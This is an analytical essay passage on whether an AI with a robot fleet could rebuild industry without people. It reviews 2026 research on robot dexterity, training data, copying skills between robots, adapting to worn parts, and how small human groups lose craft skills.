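Whether an AI can rediscover lost know-how depends on how well it learns from its own experiments, and by 2026 several groups had built systems that could do this to some extent. *JARVIS* (Zhou, Hong and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI agent that makes circuit boards with one robot arm and several ordinary desktop machines. A person asked in plain words for a filter that removes the electricity grid's hum from a signal. The agent designed the board, and the person approved its plan. The agent then printed the wiring in silver ink, placed and soldered the parts, and tested the result without human intervention. This took 2 hours and 39 minutes, not counting the design work. The board removed the hum more thoroughly than the agent's own specification required.

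The agent used unmodified machines and operated the printer through the same program a person would click through, so an AI might be able to use leftover machines without redesigning them. The agent also scanned the room to build a simulation of its workbench, then rehearsed the whole job in it. The rehearsals exposed five defects before it used any material, including a test plan that would have rejected a good board. An AI that finds some of its mistakes in simulation uses less of its leftover stock, but a simulation will miss anything its builder didn't know to include, such as grease on a fibre.

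This was a single run on a simple board, reported by the people who built the system. They supplied the machines, ink and electronic parts, so the agent did not replace anything it used. The agent explained why the board fell short of the design in one respect and drew an improved version, but it had tried that version only in simulation. Zhou and colleagues mention another system, OptoMate, in which a language model and a robot assemble optical equipment from a stated goal. Its work is closer to what the laser laboratories were doing, but the people who set up such a system have already solved many of the practical problems that those laboratories had to discover.

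Some systems do part of that setup themselves. *Self-Building Labs* (Bai, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) introduces one that starts from anything between an empty room and a working automated laboratory and builds whatever layout, robot skills and procedures are missing. This is closer to what a rebuilder would need, since rebuilding mostly means setting up processes that do not yet run. But the system still depends on someone being able to supply the equipment.

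The evidence from thin films is more mixed, and it comes from a process that chip factories use. Yanguas-Gil describes an experiment in which AI agents tried to find the shortest chemical exposure that would still grow a film properly. They worked on a simulated machine with realistic noise, and in most cases had no prior information about the process. The agents nearly always reported success, and the films grew at close to the right rate. But the exposure times varied considerably between runs, even from the same starting conditions, so the agents could find times that worked but not reliably the shortest ones. In a chip factory this could be costly because, as Yanguas-Gil points out, an error at one step can spread through several more before anyone detects it.

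*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a review of AI agents, concludes that AI in automated laboratories can complete parts of the experimental cycle with limited equipment, but that this does not make it a general scientist able to work unattended. It cites a 2025 study in which AI that was good at answering questions about a field was not reliably competent in the laboratory. This fits the trial with novices, although here the AI itself had difficulty with the laboratory work. The planning ability assumed in the reference case would help, but the AI would still have to notice when an experiment's results were misleading.

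These systems habitually write down what they learn, which could matter more than their present skill. The language model behind the circuit-board agent keeps no memory between sessions, so the agent has to write everything down. It records its goal, plan and expected result before each action, and what it learned afterwards. It also keeps notes on what has worked and failed on each machine. *LabEvolver* (2026) similarly describes a laboratory agent that improves without retraining by accumulating records of its physical experience. The laser builders didn't routinely keep such records, and some of what they knew about their own equipment reached others only through visits and phone calls. An AI that rediscovered a lost process while keeping these records would have most of the process in writing from the start, and every other copy of the AI could read it.

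## Human hands and robot hands

Written instructions for reviving a factory help only a rebuilder that can carry them out. In the first months, many of the steps would be repairs to machines that had stood idle. People do most such repairs by hand, often in awkward places and partly by feel.

### What rebuilding asks of hands

If a water pump stands in the damp for a year, its bolts can rust in place. To free one, a mechanic soaks it in oil, fits a wrench and pulls gradually harder. If the thread breaks free, the resistance drops with a small jerk. If the bolt itself is starting to tear, it gives softly and keeps giving. A mechanic who feels this stops pulling and tries heat, or works the bolt back and forth. Otherwise the head snaps off and the mechanic has to drill out the rest.

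Other jobs also depend on touch. An electrician pushing a new cable through a wall cannot see the far end, and has to judge from the resistance whether the cable has reached a bend or snagged on a nail. A mechanic fitting a bearing onto a shaft can often feel that it is slightly crooked before seeing it, and forcing the bearing can ruin both parts.

Some of the work is also hard to reach. In the debate with Cotra, Lee mentioned climbing telephone poles to replace fibre-optic cable and moving through crawl spaces to connect it. He thought a robot could do 99% of many such jobs, but a person would still have to be there for the last 1%. In the reference case there is nobody to do that 1%, so a broken pump stays broken if a robot can do only most of the repair.

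### Why touch and grip are hard for robots

The human hand can move in more than twenty independent ways, and much of the muscle that drives it sits in the forearm and pulls on the fingers through tendons. A robot's designer can put motors in the fingers, where only small, weak ones fit, or run cables from the forearm, but these stretch and fray. The roboticist Rodney Brooks writes in *Why Today’s Humanoids Won’t Learn Dexterity* (2025) that the dominant robot hand is still a pair of parallel fingers that open and close, a design from the mid-1960s. He says nobody has built jointed fingers that are strong and durable enough for real industrial use. Brooks has an interest in the question because his company makes wheeled warehouse robots that compete with humanoids, but he also spent decades building humanoids.

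Dexterity also depends on touch. Brooks cites research that counted about 17,000 pressure sensors in the hairless skin of a human hand, with about 1,000 at the tip of each finger. In one demonstration from a Swedish laboratory, a woman took a match from a box and lit it in seven seconds. With her fingertips numbed, she fumbled several attempts and took about four times as long, although she could still see the match and feel the rest of her hand. The demonstration was a pair of videos of one person, and she still managed to light the match with numb fingertips.

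Touch matters partly because people use it to judge how hard to grip. When two fingers lift an object, friction has to carry its weight. Fingers that each press with a force *N* can hold up a weight of at most 2*μN*, where *μ* measures how well the surfaces grip each other. A one-kilogram steel part weighs about 10 newtons. If *μ* is 0.5, each finger has to press with 10 newtons, but if a film of oil cuts *μ* to 0.1, each has to press with 50. A camera may not reveal the oil, but nerve endings in people's fingers pick up the tiny vibrations of an object starting to slip, and people tighten their grip before it falls. A robot that cannot sense slip must either squeeze everything hard, which crushes fragile objects, or sometimes drop things.

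Dancing and running need much less of this. Understanding AI's *Why humanoid robots won’t catch up to human workers any time soon* (2026) reports that a humanoid ran 100 metres in 8.86 seconds, well under the human record. But Karol Hausman, a co-founder of the robotics company Physical Intelligence, told the newsletter that picking up a Coke can is very difficult for a robot.

Finally, a repairer keeps meeting unfamiliar objects, because no two bolts rust the same way. A robot policy tends to work best on objects and scenes like those in its training data. According to *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026), general-purpose policies often fail when conditions differ from those in training, and the difference can be as ordinary as the height of a table, the position of a camera or the wording of an instruction.

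### Whether bodies or minds are the limit

Cotra thinks software holds humanoid robots back more than their bodies do, as it did with self-driving cars. If she is right, thousands of existing robot bodies would become useful as soon as someone wrote good enough software. Lee has doubts about the bodies, including their hands, energy use and repair costs. He imagined a prototype that costs a million dollars, runs for an hour or two on a charge and needs repairs after a few days.

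Hindustan Times' *Humanoid robots are coming* claims that the top robot hands now match or surpass the dexterity of a human hand, which seems to contradict Brooks. Both could be right if the best robot hands can move as finely as a person's for a while in a laboratory but aren't strong or durable enough for factory work.

One way to separate the limits of a robot's body from those of its mind is to let a person control it. *RoboDojo* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) did this on 18 real tasks with three models of two-armed robot. The tasks included capping a pen, hanging up mugs, inserting tubes into holes and plugging in a charger. Each of ten robot policies attempted every task ten times, and three judges scored each attempt under a double-blind protocol. The best policy succeeded in 23 of its 180 attempts, or 12.8%, and none of the ten plugged in the charger. Expert human operators controlling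 the same arms remotely succeeded every time.

So the policies, not the bodies, held the robots back on these tasks, which is strong evidence for Cotra's view. The evidence is limited, though, because the researchers chose tasks that the arms could do, mostly light work at a table. The operators also each had more than 1,500 hours of practice and had helped record the training data. An operator controlling the same arms might well fail to free a rusted bolt, because the arms were too weak or the operator could not feel the bolt begin to tear.

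Chen and colleagues also tested 30 policies on 42 simulated tasks. The best policy succeeded 8.8% of the time, compared with 76% for people. On tasks that needed precision, the best policy succeeded 12% of the time, compared with 64% for people. On instructions absent from the training data, no policy reached 2%, while people succeeded about 80% of the time. Changing the lighting, background, clutter and objects reduced the score of the policy that did best in familiar scenes from 22 points out of 100 to under 2.

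Those results date from July 2026, and the simulated ones have since improved. According to 环球网's *Manifold AI流形空间登顶RoboDojo主榜 物理AI加速走向产线* (2026), a Chinese news report from December, a newer model from Manifold AI reached 36% on the simulated tasks. The score rose fourfold in five months with no change to the robots, as one would expect if software were the main limit. But simulators model contact between surfaces poorly, so real robots may not improve as much at plugging in chargers.

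It is still uncertain how far an AI's ability to plan would help it move a hand. Hindustan Times reports that OpenAI's Astra, a language model not designed for physical work, taught itself to paint a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge when connected to a robotic arm and a camera. This suggests that the ability to plan helps somewhat, although small errors in force that would strip a screw's thread do little harm in painting.

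### The missing data

Brooks argues that robot companies are collecting the wrong kind of data to train better software for hands. He points out that earlier successes in machine learning relied on decades of work on how to record the world. Speech recognition, for instance, builds on the work of telephone engineers, who found which parts of a sound signal a listener needs to understand speech. But nobody has established how to record touch, store it or play it back.

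Companies instead train their robots mainly on video of people's hands or on recordings of people operating robots. Brooks quotes his colleague Benjie Holson, who says that the operator in these recordings feels no force at the wrist and can do little more with the fingers than open and close them. Judging from videos, Holson guesses that the resulting robots are precise to one to three centimetres, which is good enough for folding towels. Some academic groups are trying to record more. In one project at MIT, a person wears a glove with a robot hand fixed to it and moves the robot's fingers with their own, while sensors in the robot's fingers and palm record what it touches.

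Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, estimates in *Closing the 100,000 Year “Data Gap” in Robotics* (2025) that a person would need about 100,000 years to read or view the text and images used to train a large model. The largest set of robot data he knew of, with video matched to the robot's own movements, held about one year of data, which many robots working together had collected in less than a year. At that rate, collecting as much data for robots would take 100,000 years.

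The figure illustrates the size of the problem and is not a forecast of when anyone will solve it. It assumes that collection never speeds up and that a robot needs as much data as a language model, and Goldberg himself expects general-purpose robots to become common eventually. His argument about substitutes for robot data is more important. Simulation works well for walking and flying, but handling objects depends on friction and tiny deformations that are very hard to measure, and an error of less than a millimetre can make a robot drop a glass. YouTube holds about 35,000 years of video, but nobody can yet recover precise finger movements from it. In the interview *Robotics, Art, and the 100,000-Year Data Gap* (Goldberg and Euchner, 2026), he restated the problem, again stressing friction and touch.

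Goldberg proposes using conventional engineering to make robots reliable at narrow jobs, putting them to work, and saving the data they produce. Ambi Robotics, a company he co-founded, collected 22 years' worth of robot data in four years by sorting more than 100 million packages.

Other roboticists are more hopeful about data. At a robotics conference in May 2025, six roboticists debated whether data would solve robotics. MIT CSAIL's *MIT roboticists debate the future of robotics* records the view that robots will probably need both data and explicit models of physics. It Can Think's *Maybe Data Really is All You Need*, a roboticist's response to the debate, argues that data will eventually be enough. Its main evidence is that cheap robot arms and hand-held recording tools have made data much easier to collect. It also predicts that recordings of human operators will run out, and that robots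 will then have to improve through their own practice.

Since then companies have collected far more data than Goldberg's one year, mostly by recording people. In April 2026, Generalist AI's *GEN-1* introduced a robot model trained on half a million hours, or about 57 years, of recordings from devices that people wore while doing ordinary tasks. In October, Nature Will (2026) announced a model for many-jointed hands trained on more than a million hours, or about 114 years, of first-person video. By these figures, the gap has shrunk from 100,000 to one to less than 1,000 to one. But Goldberg counted robsots' movements, and these are recordings of people, so the gap has shrunk less than the figures suggest.

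Generalist AI's results suggest that the human recordings help. After training on them, its model needed only about an hour of robot data for each new task, and the company reports success rates of 99% on several simple ones. Models trained on the same tasks without first learning from the recordings averaged 19%. Brooks's objection is harder to settle because none of the tasks that reached 99% depends much on fine touch.

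In the reference case, nobody is left to wear the recording devices once people are gone, so the AI has only the existing recordings and its robots' own experience to learn from. But 10,000 robots working around the clock would produce 10,000 years of data a year, and would reach Goldberg's 100,000 years in a decade if they lasted that long.

### Robots at work in 2026

Most figures for robots in real factories come from the companies that make or use them. Xiaomi, a Chinese electronics and car company, has tried a humanoid on its own production line, and CHIP's *Robot awansował z praktykanta. Tylko jeden punkt dzieli robota Xiaomi od człowieka* (2026) describes the results. City News Service's *New Labor Clocks In* covers 15 Kuavo humanoids, made by Leju Robotics, that load parts at a wheel-bearing manufacturer. The table lists these results alongside those from the independent test and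 Generalist AI's own trials.

| Source | Task | Success rate | Conditions | Human help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, July 2026 | 18 varied tasks | 12.8% for the best policy | Independent test, 180 attempts | 100 demonstrations per task |
| Generalist AI, April 2026 | Folding boxes, packing phones, servicing robot vacuums | 99% | Company's own test | About one hour of robot data per task; none during long runs |
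| CHIP, July 2026 | Supplying nuts to a car assembly station | 98%, against about 99% for people | Company's figures from its factory | Unknown |
| CHIP, July 2026 | Sorting flexible panels; folding empty containers | 90% | Company's figures from its factory | Unknown |
| City News Service, 2026 | Loading bearing parts | Above 98% | One year in a working factory | About 15,000 practice grasps beforehand |

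The choice of tasks probably explains a good deal of the gap between 12.8% and 99%. Generalist AI showed the tasks that worked best, and it acknowledges that others it tried did not reach 99%. Its model was not among the ten policies in the independent test, and its much larger store of human recordings may explain a smaller part of the gap. The amount of robot data does not explain it, because the independent test also used about an hour of demonstrations per task. Testing Generalist AI's model independently on the charger task would be more informative than more box-folding trials.

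Xiaomi's robot improved quickly, from 90.2% in March to 98% in July, but CHIP points out that the company has not disclosed how often people had to step in or the robot needed servicing. A small error rate also compounds over a long job. If a repair takes 50 steps and a robot gets each one right 98% of the time, it finishes without a mistake in only 36% of attempts. At 99% per step, the figure is 61%. People make mistakes at that rate too, but they usually notice and correct them. Generalist AI reports some similar corrections by robots, such as one setting down a washer it had knocked out of place and picking it up again.

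These robots are slow. A Kuavo takes 35 to 40 seconds to load a part that a skilled worker loads in about 15. UBTech, another Chinese maker, told the Financial Times that its Walker S2 humanoid was 30% to 50% as productive as a human worker (Jacobs, *These humanoid robots can only work half as fast as humans*). A person also has to change the robot's hands when it moves to a different kind of task. In the reference case, another robot would have to do that.

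The work is also simple by the standards of a repair shop. City News Service expects humanoids to load, carry and sort, but not to wire, weld or polish in car factories for at least another eight years. That forecast may be too cautious given how fast robot control policies are improving, but wiring and welding are among the first skills a rebuilder would need.

### Wear and breakdown

A robot with perfect hands would still be a poor worker if they wore out in a month, and makers of humanoids have published little about durability. City News Service reports that the Kuavo robots meet the required standard for average time between failures, but it does not give the figure. It also reports that they ran for about 1,000 hours in their first year and handled more than 60,000 parts. That is about one part a minute, which suggests that the 1,000 hours is a total for all 15 robots. Each would then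 have worked for about 67 hours that year, less than two weeks of full-time work for a person, and such a short run shows almost nothing about wear.

Simpler machines last much longer. Elite Robots (2026) claims an average of 100,000 hours between failures, or more than 11 years of continuous running, for the industrial arms that Generalist AI used. The figure comes from the seller, but an arm with a few large joints, bolted down in a clean room, could plausibly outlast a walking machine with dozens of small ones. Fingers are likely to fail early because they have the smallest parts and touch everything, and the dust and grease in an abandoned factory would make them fail sooner.

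People get ill and injured too, and some injuries are permanent, but most small damage to a human body heals without a spare part.

How much breakdowns would affect a fleet of 10,000 robots depends heavily on the failure rate, which nobody has published. If each robot worked 16 hours a day and broke down once a week, like the one with the worn elbow motor in Lee's example, about 1,430 would fail every day. If each repair took ten hours of another robot's time, repairs would take about 9% of the fleet's labour, which is probably manageable. Parts are a bigger problem, because at one new part per breakdown the fleet would need more than 500,000 a year. If the robots averaged 1,000 working hours between failures instead, it would need about 58,000. Lee allowed that an AI needing only a thousand bodies could get by with robots that broke down every week, but that assumes somebody is still making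 the parts.

### Redesigning machines around poor hands

The best counterargument is that the robots may not need good hands. Lee himself suggested that many cheap, reliable robots with bad hands could do most tasks if somebody redesigned the world's machines with, for example, bigger knobs. Shipping has already changed in a similar way. Brooks describes how soft packaging and suction grippers developed together until suction became the easiest way to pick up the packages.

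Robots are getting cheaper. Hindustan Times reports that the average price of a humanoid from the Chinese maker Unitree fell by 72% between 2023 and 2025, to about 166,000 yuan. In *The people building humanoid robots say the hype is running ahead*, Jacobs quotes a McKinsey partner who estimates that the robot itself accounts for only about $20 of every $100 spent on putting one to work. Most of the rest pays for equipment that protects people from the robot, an expense that would disappear in a world without people.

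The difficulty is starting the redesign. Shippers changed their packaging because they sent millions of parcels, and they had people to run the packaging plants during the change. In the reference case, the idle machines all have screws, clips and connectors made for human fingers. The robots would have to undo these with their poor hands before they could fit fasteners that suit them better.

An AI could avoid part of this problem by choosing its work carefully. It could start with computer-controlled machine tools, which need hands mainly for loading, and use them to make grips, jigs and oversized handles. It could also cut off a rusted bolt instead of freeing it, though that would use up some leftover stock. This approach would work best in a modern factory, where one new fitting might suit hundreds of identical machines. It would help least with an old substation or a cable under a floor,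 where each job is different and the robot has to reach the part before replacing it.

Redesign might also begin before people disappear, but Lee thinks companies will mostly use specialised robots for 95% to 99% of a job and pay a person to do the rest, because that is cheaper than building a machine that can do everything. A factory automated this way could be extremely productive and still stop on the first day without people.

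### What 10,000 robots could do

Enough humanoids already exist for the reference case. City News Service puts Chinese shipments at about 18,000 in 2025 and expects 62,500 in 2026, or about 80,000 over the two years. Fox News' *Humanoid robots hit mass production in China* describes one production line that finishes a robot every 30 minutes. Lee said a rapid rise in the number of humanoids, even mediocre ones, would be a sign he was wrong, and the expected increase, which would more than triple shipments in a year, looks like such a rise. He also wanted evidence about cost and ease of repair, but so far only the evidence on cost is clear.

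If UBTech's range of 30% to 50% held for all 10,000 robots, and they worked 20 hours a day to a person's eight, they would do the work of 7,500 to 12,500 people, which is close to the size of the human group. But this estimate covers only loading, carrying and sorting, and it assumes that the robots could work those hours without constant repair. The survivors could do these jobs and also handle the wiring and the rusted bolts.

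Better software would quickly expand what the robots can do. An AI that could control the arms as well as the expert operators in the independent test would be able to plug in connectors and insert tubes with existing robots. A new policy could be copied with almost no effort, although it may not work equally well on every model of robot. But software would not strengthen a weak wrist or add touch sensors to a finger that lacks them. The AI might therefore run a clean, modern warehouse with little trouble but be unable to loosen a stuck valve on its cooling water supply.

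## Passing on physical skill

If one of the 10,000 robots learns to loosen a stuck valve, another robot with the same body could load its policy file. A human mechanic could teach the trick to a few apprentices, but each would have to practise it from the beginning. The claim that AI cannot pass on physical skill therefore seems wrong for robots with the same body. But copying a file would not let a robot take a skill from human workers or from a robot with a different body.

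### Learning from people who are gone

A robot can learn from vanished workers only through what somebody recorded, so what matters is how much skill a recording can carry.

The Russian news report *Nvidia научила роботов перенимать навыки у людей* (2026) describes Nvidia's GR00T 2, a robot model which suggests that video can pass on a good deal of physical skill. Nvidia trained the model mainly on 402,730 hours of video that people filmed from their own viewpoint while working. The model learns to predict what the cameras will see next as well as how the robot should move. It can therefore learn from footage of people, because a drawer slides open in much the same way whether a person or a robot pulls it. In one test, the model learned four laboratory procedures from cameras on a person's head and wrists, then carried out all four with a pair of robot hands, although nobody had demonstrated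 them by operating that robot.

How people record a skill also seems to matter. The robotics company LiberAI (2026) compared ordinary web video with recordings from a glove that tracks the wearer's hand, and reports that 10,000 hours from the glove trained a robot better than 2 million hours of web video. LiberAI makes the glove, so somebody else should repeat the comparison. The company's best model succeeded in 63.5% of attempts at picking things up and putting them down, but in only 10.5% of attempts at the hardest group of tasks.

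If the glove result holds, an AI would inherit mostly the less useful kind of recording. Training films and factory cameras show people at work, but few of those people wore instruments on their hands. Even the glove tracks only position and movement, so it would show how a mechanic turned the wrench but not how hard, which is what matters when loosening a rusted bolt.

### Copying between robots of the same model

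A policy is easy to copy. Physical Intelligence's π0.7, one of the leading robot models of 2026, has about 5 billion parameters. At two bytes each, they would take up around 10 gigabytes, which fits on a memory card.

A copied skill may still work badly, because two robots of the same model differ slightly. In *SPACE*, Lee, Jeon and colleagues (2026) trained a policy to lift a box onto a desk with one Franka arm, a common research robot. The policy succeeded in 98% of attempts on that arm, but only 18% on another arm of the same model.

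The policy had learned which commands to send, but an arm rarely moves exactly as commanded. It usually falls a little short, by an amount that depends on wear, manufacturing differences and the tension in its cables. When the researchers replayed one recorded set of commands on both arms, the original arm strayed from the recorded path by an average of 6.3 millimetres and the other by 32.6 millimetres.

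To fix this, they trained the policy to predict only the desired movement, Δ*p*. A small separate program then calculates the command *u* as *u* = *W*Δ*p* + *b*. To find *W* and *b*, the arm makes random movements for about a minute and compares each command with its result. With this calibration, the second arm succeeded in 84% of attempts. The program also keeps adjusting as the arm works. When the researchers made the box almost six times heavier, the ordinary policy never completed the task, while the policy with the adjusting program succeeded in 92% of attempts.

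Copying a skill takes roughly a minute per robot, and 10,000 robots could all calibrate at once. The method specifies how far the hand should move but not how hard it should push, and two pushes of different strength can move an object equally far. The researchers acknowledge this gap, which matters for repair work. Copying also spreads faults, so a policy that strips threads would strip them across the whole fleet. An AI would be wise to try each new policy on a few robots first.

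### Moving skill to a different body

A robot with longer arms or differently placed joints cannot simply repeat another robot's movements, and sometimes cannot make them at all. Roboticists deal with this by training one policy on many bodies, translating movements into terms that different bodies share, and letting the new robot practise. Most recent systems combine these methods.

In 2023 the Open X-Embodiment project trained policies on a large pool of data from many types of robot and found that they benefited from the mixture. But *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (Google DeepMind, 2025) noted that there were still few cases of a robot performing a task that only another type of robot had practised. The paper's own model controls a small two-armed tabletop robot, a pair of Franka arms and a humanoid. Its training method, motion transfer, aligns the data from the three so that the model can learn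 what their movements have in common. After this training, each robot could do some tasks for which only another had supplied data. The humanoid gained most from the other robots' data, because it had little of its own, but motion transfer itself helped it less. Google DeepMind suspects that the method works less well when robots' bodies differ greatly.

Translating a skill between robots often means describing the task by the path of the gripper instead of the angles of the joints. Each robot then works out how to move its own joints to follow that path. Lee, Jeon and colleagues trained a policy to sweep a cloth aside using data from a UR5, an industrial arm, and ran it on a Franka that had never done the task. The policy succeeded in 92% of attempts, while one trained on the UR5's raw commands always failed. Other recent models also use the relative motion of the hand to describe actions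 in a form that different robots can share, according to the short survey in *WLA³* (2026). A gripper's path is less helpful when the new robot has a different kind of hand and must hold the object another way.

The most impressive result comes from Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026). The team had collected laundry-folding data mostly on small, light robots and none on a pair of much larger and heavier UR5 arms. The model succeeded in 80% of its attempts to fold shirts with the UR5 arms. Ten very experienced human operators, who had also never folded a shirt with those arms, succeeded in 80.6%.

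The model also changed its technique. Operators of the small robots often tilt the gripper to pin the cloth against the table, but on the large arms the model lowered the gripper straight down, which suited the arms' position better. The model did best when a second model generated images of how the scene should look a few seconds later. These images show the next goal in a form the new robot can use, whatever movements the old one made.

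The company tested its own model, and every robot in the tests had the same simple type of two-fingered gripper. A robot can also handle a shirt successfully despite small errors in force. Ai and colleagues report success rates of 60% to 80% for unfamiliar tasks or unfamiliar pairings of task and robot, compared with over 90% for many familiar tasks.

*OmniAct* (Krishna, 2026) tried a much wider range of bodies by generating a million in simulation. The policy receives a description of each robot's joints, how they connect and where they appear in the camera's view. On bodies and scenes that were not in its training data, it succeeded 63.0% of the time, compared with 57.9% for the strongest rival and 17.8% for π0.5, an earlier Physical Intelligence model. Describing the joints was therefore only modestly better than the best alternative. OpenAI's Astra, the language model that painted the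 bridge, scored 41.1% on the kinds of task it attempted, while the specialised policy scored 64.7%, so general ability does not yet replace training on bodies.

Practice closes much of the remaining gap. Across 50 tasks, Nvidia's model succeeded in 40% of attempts with no demonstrations on the robot being tested, 71% with one per task and 95% with five. Five demonstrations took less than three minutes, and the extra training took half an hour on one graphics card. Google DeepMind (2026) says its newest small model adapts to an unfamiliar two-armed robot in a few hours, typically with fewer than 200 examples. Dream Labs claims in *Zero-Shot to New Robots* (2026) that its method needs no practice, though only for two-armed robots with simple grippers.

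In the reference case, nobody is left to give the demonstrations. A robot could use its own successes instead. If it succeeded in 40% of attempts, it would need 12 or 13 tries on average to collect five successes. It would have to recognise its successes and avoid destroying the valve when it failed. The 40% is also an average, and a robot that never succeeds at a task cannot learn it this way.

An AI that can plan could also coach a robot. Ai and colleagues had people talk π0.7 through jobs such as loading an air fryer, one instruction at a time. They then trained another model to give the instructions, and the robot did about as well as it had with a person. Nvidia had a reasoning model mark on the camera image where to grip an object and where to put it. This raised the success rate on short object-moving tasks from 40% to 92% on one robot and from 30% to 70% on another. Words and pictures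 can evidently pass part of a physical skill from one machine to another, as they do between people.

### Robots patched with salvaged parts

After a few years without a supplier, robots that started out identical would differ. One might have loose gears in its shoulder and an elbow motor salvaged from another model, while another might have a finger that no longer bends. The practical question is how much each robot would have to relearn.

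*Taming VLAs under Robot Execution Errors* (Lee, Baek and colleagues, 2026) studies worn joints. When gears wear, friction rises and a gap opens between their teeth, so the motor turns a little before the arm follows. The method compares each commanded movement with the movement the joint sensors measure, then adjusts the policy so that later commands allow for the error. It doesn't need anyone to judge whether the task succeeded.

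| Change to the robot | Adjustment | Comparison policy | Adjusted policy | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another arm of the same model | About a minute of random movements | 18% | 84% | Lee, Jeon and colleagues |
| One year of use | Correction while working | 43% | 74% | Lee, Baek and colleagues |
| Worn elbow, simulated | Correction while working | 56% | 62% | Lee, Baek and colleagues |
| All joints worn, simulated | Correction while working | 30% | 39% | Lee, Baek and colleagues |

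The real arm in the table is weaker evidence about wear than it seems, because a brand-new arm also started at 43% and rose to 76%, and its movements missed their commands by nearly as much as the older arm's did. The simulation is more informative about serious damage. In it, an undamaged arm succeeded 97% of the time, so continuous correction recovered only a small part of the success rate lost to worn joints. The researchers chose how severe the simulated wear was, and real wear might be milder or worse.

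A joint that stops moving altogether may be easier to work around, because its position is at least known. *CAPABLE* (2026) describes a policy that learned in simulation to work with one joint locked. With no practice on the real arm, the policy succeeded there in 80% of 30 trials, against 43% for another learning method. The researchers locked the joint in software, and the rest of the arm worked normally.

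Salvaged motors may also be weak, or lose strength as they heat up. The method in *Test-Time Adaptation of Manipulation Policies Under Actuator Degradation* (2026) uses readings such as temperature and voltage to correct the commands without changing the policy. Faulty sensors are harder to deal with. Wear can cause a joint's position sensor to slip (*Self-Adaptive VLA for Robust Robot Deployment*, 2026), so that the arm's actual position differs from its readings. Comparing commands with those readings may not reveal the error, in which case the robot would need a camera to find it.

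None of these tests covers the elbow motor from another robot model, which might change the arm's strength, speed and range at once. Krishna's approach comes closest, because the AI could measure the rebuilt arm and give the policy its new layout. Adapting to the other changes would probably take practice. If, pessimistically, each of the 10,000 robots needed Nvidia's half hour of training for each of 50 tasks, the total would be 250,000 hours on one graphics card, or about ten days on 1,000 cards. That would use chips the AI may need for other work, but it would not delay a recovery by years.

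Sometimes relearning is the wrong response. *Physical AI* (2026) gives the example of a loose camera mount, which someone should tighten and recalibrate. A policy that retrains after every deviation can learn to compensate for a failing machine, hiding the damage until something breaks. For badly worn robots, then, gears and bearings are likely to be scarcer than teaching.

### How people pass on skill

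People adapt to a changed body much better than robots do. A mechanic with a sprained wrist can usually find another way to hold the wrench the same day. But each new mechanic has to learn the trade from the start. An electrician's apprenticeship in the United States usually takes four or five years, and the teacher works more slowly while training the apprentice.

Human survivors have to keep training new workers, because workers retire and die. If a colony has 30 electricians and each works for 30 years, it loses about one a year. With four-year apprenticeships, it needs four people in training at all times to maintain that number. If only one or two people know a trade, an accident can leave the colony with no one to practice or teach it.

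Small groups might also lose skill more gradually. In 2004 the anthropologist Joseph Henrich proposed a model to explain why the people of Tasmania, whom rising seas had cut off from Australia, had such a simple set of tools when Europeans arrived. *The Tasmania Effect*, a blog post (Farrell, 2010), quotes Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson's summary that the Tasmanians had lost some of their ancestors' tools and had not developed others that appeared 150 kilometres to the north. Henrich attributed this mainly to imperfect learning.

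In his model, everyone tries to copy the most skilled person. A typical pupil falls short of the teacher by an amount *α*, but pupils vary, and *β* measures by how much. With *N* learners, average skill changes in each generation by about

−*α* + *β*(ln *N* + 0.577).

A larger group is more likely to include someone who matches or beats the teacher, and the next generation copies that person. A skill needs about 1,700 learners to hold steady if *α* is eight times *β*, and about 12,400 if it is ten times *β*, which is more than all the survivors in the reference case. Only people learning that particular craft count towards these totals. With 50 learners, a craft declines unless *α* is below about 4.5 times *β*.

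Farrell found the argument plausible but noted that it seemed to rest more on modelling than on evidence. Critics such as the anthropologist Dwight Read argue that the complexity of hunter-gatherers' tools depends more on their environment than on the size of their population. People may also give up a tool because they no longer need it, which is not a loss of skill in the same sense.

A commenter on Farrell's post objected that such losses happen in societies without writing, whereas modern people could look up any skill they needed. Another replied that factories with the same equipment and plans can perform very differently. In Henrich's terms, manuals and videos reduce *α*, but less for skills that depend on touch. A third commenter pointed out that in a small population only the most common operations would come up often enough for a surgeon to become competent. A surgeon with an excellent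 textbook can still see a rare condition only once in a career. This lack of practice seems a more pressing danger for 10,000 survivors than the decline in Henrich's model, which takes generations.

### What remains of the claim

For robots of the same model, Henrich's problem almost disappears. A copied file is as good as the original, so *α* is zero and a single copy is enough to preserve the skill. The claim that AI cannot pass on physical skill is therefore wrong for a fleet of similar robots, and evidence from 2025 and 2026 has weakened it considerably for robots with different arms. The claim still holds for skills that human workers never recorded, and it may hold for work that depends on fine control of force, because none of these results shows a robot passing on that kind of skill to one with a very different hand.

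If a robot learns such a skill, no one has to teach it from scratch again. The AI may have to adapt the skill to each patched arm, and it must keep a copy of the file that stores the skill and a working chip to run it on. The survivors would have to train each new generation of electricians, even if they never forgot anything about wiring.

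## Food for people, electricity and working chips for AI

An AI needs no food, but it needs electricity whenever it runs, and its robots have to cool its chips and repair one another. Farming and server maintenance both take labour that could otherwise go into rebuilding. That labour is each side's upkeep burden, and the two burdens can be compared as shares of total labour.

### The work of feeding people

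If 50% to 80% of the survivors farmed, as in pre-industrial societies, only 2,000 to 5,000 of the 10,000 would be left for all other work, including nursing, building and making clothes.

Rodriguez thought survivors could do much better. With seeds from seed vaults, crop rotation and simple fertilisers, they could approach the efficiency of farming after the British agricultural revolution, when one farm worker could support five other people. One person in six would then farm, freeing more than 8,300 of the 10,000 for other work. Fertilisers are easy to find on a small scale, since wood ash supplies potassium, manure supplies nitrogen and crushed bones supply phosphorus. But the survivors would need some knowledge of chemistry and a smith who could forge a ploughshare or the gears of a seed drill.

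The 17% figure applies only if the survivors farm well. The reference case also starts with adults only, so farming's share of the workforce would rise as the colony had children. If children made up a third of the colony, the same one-sixth of the population would be a quarter of the adults. The survivors would also have to cook, fetch firewood, clean water and mill grain, which Rodriguez calls very time-consuming though not technically difficult.

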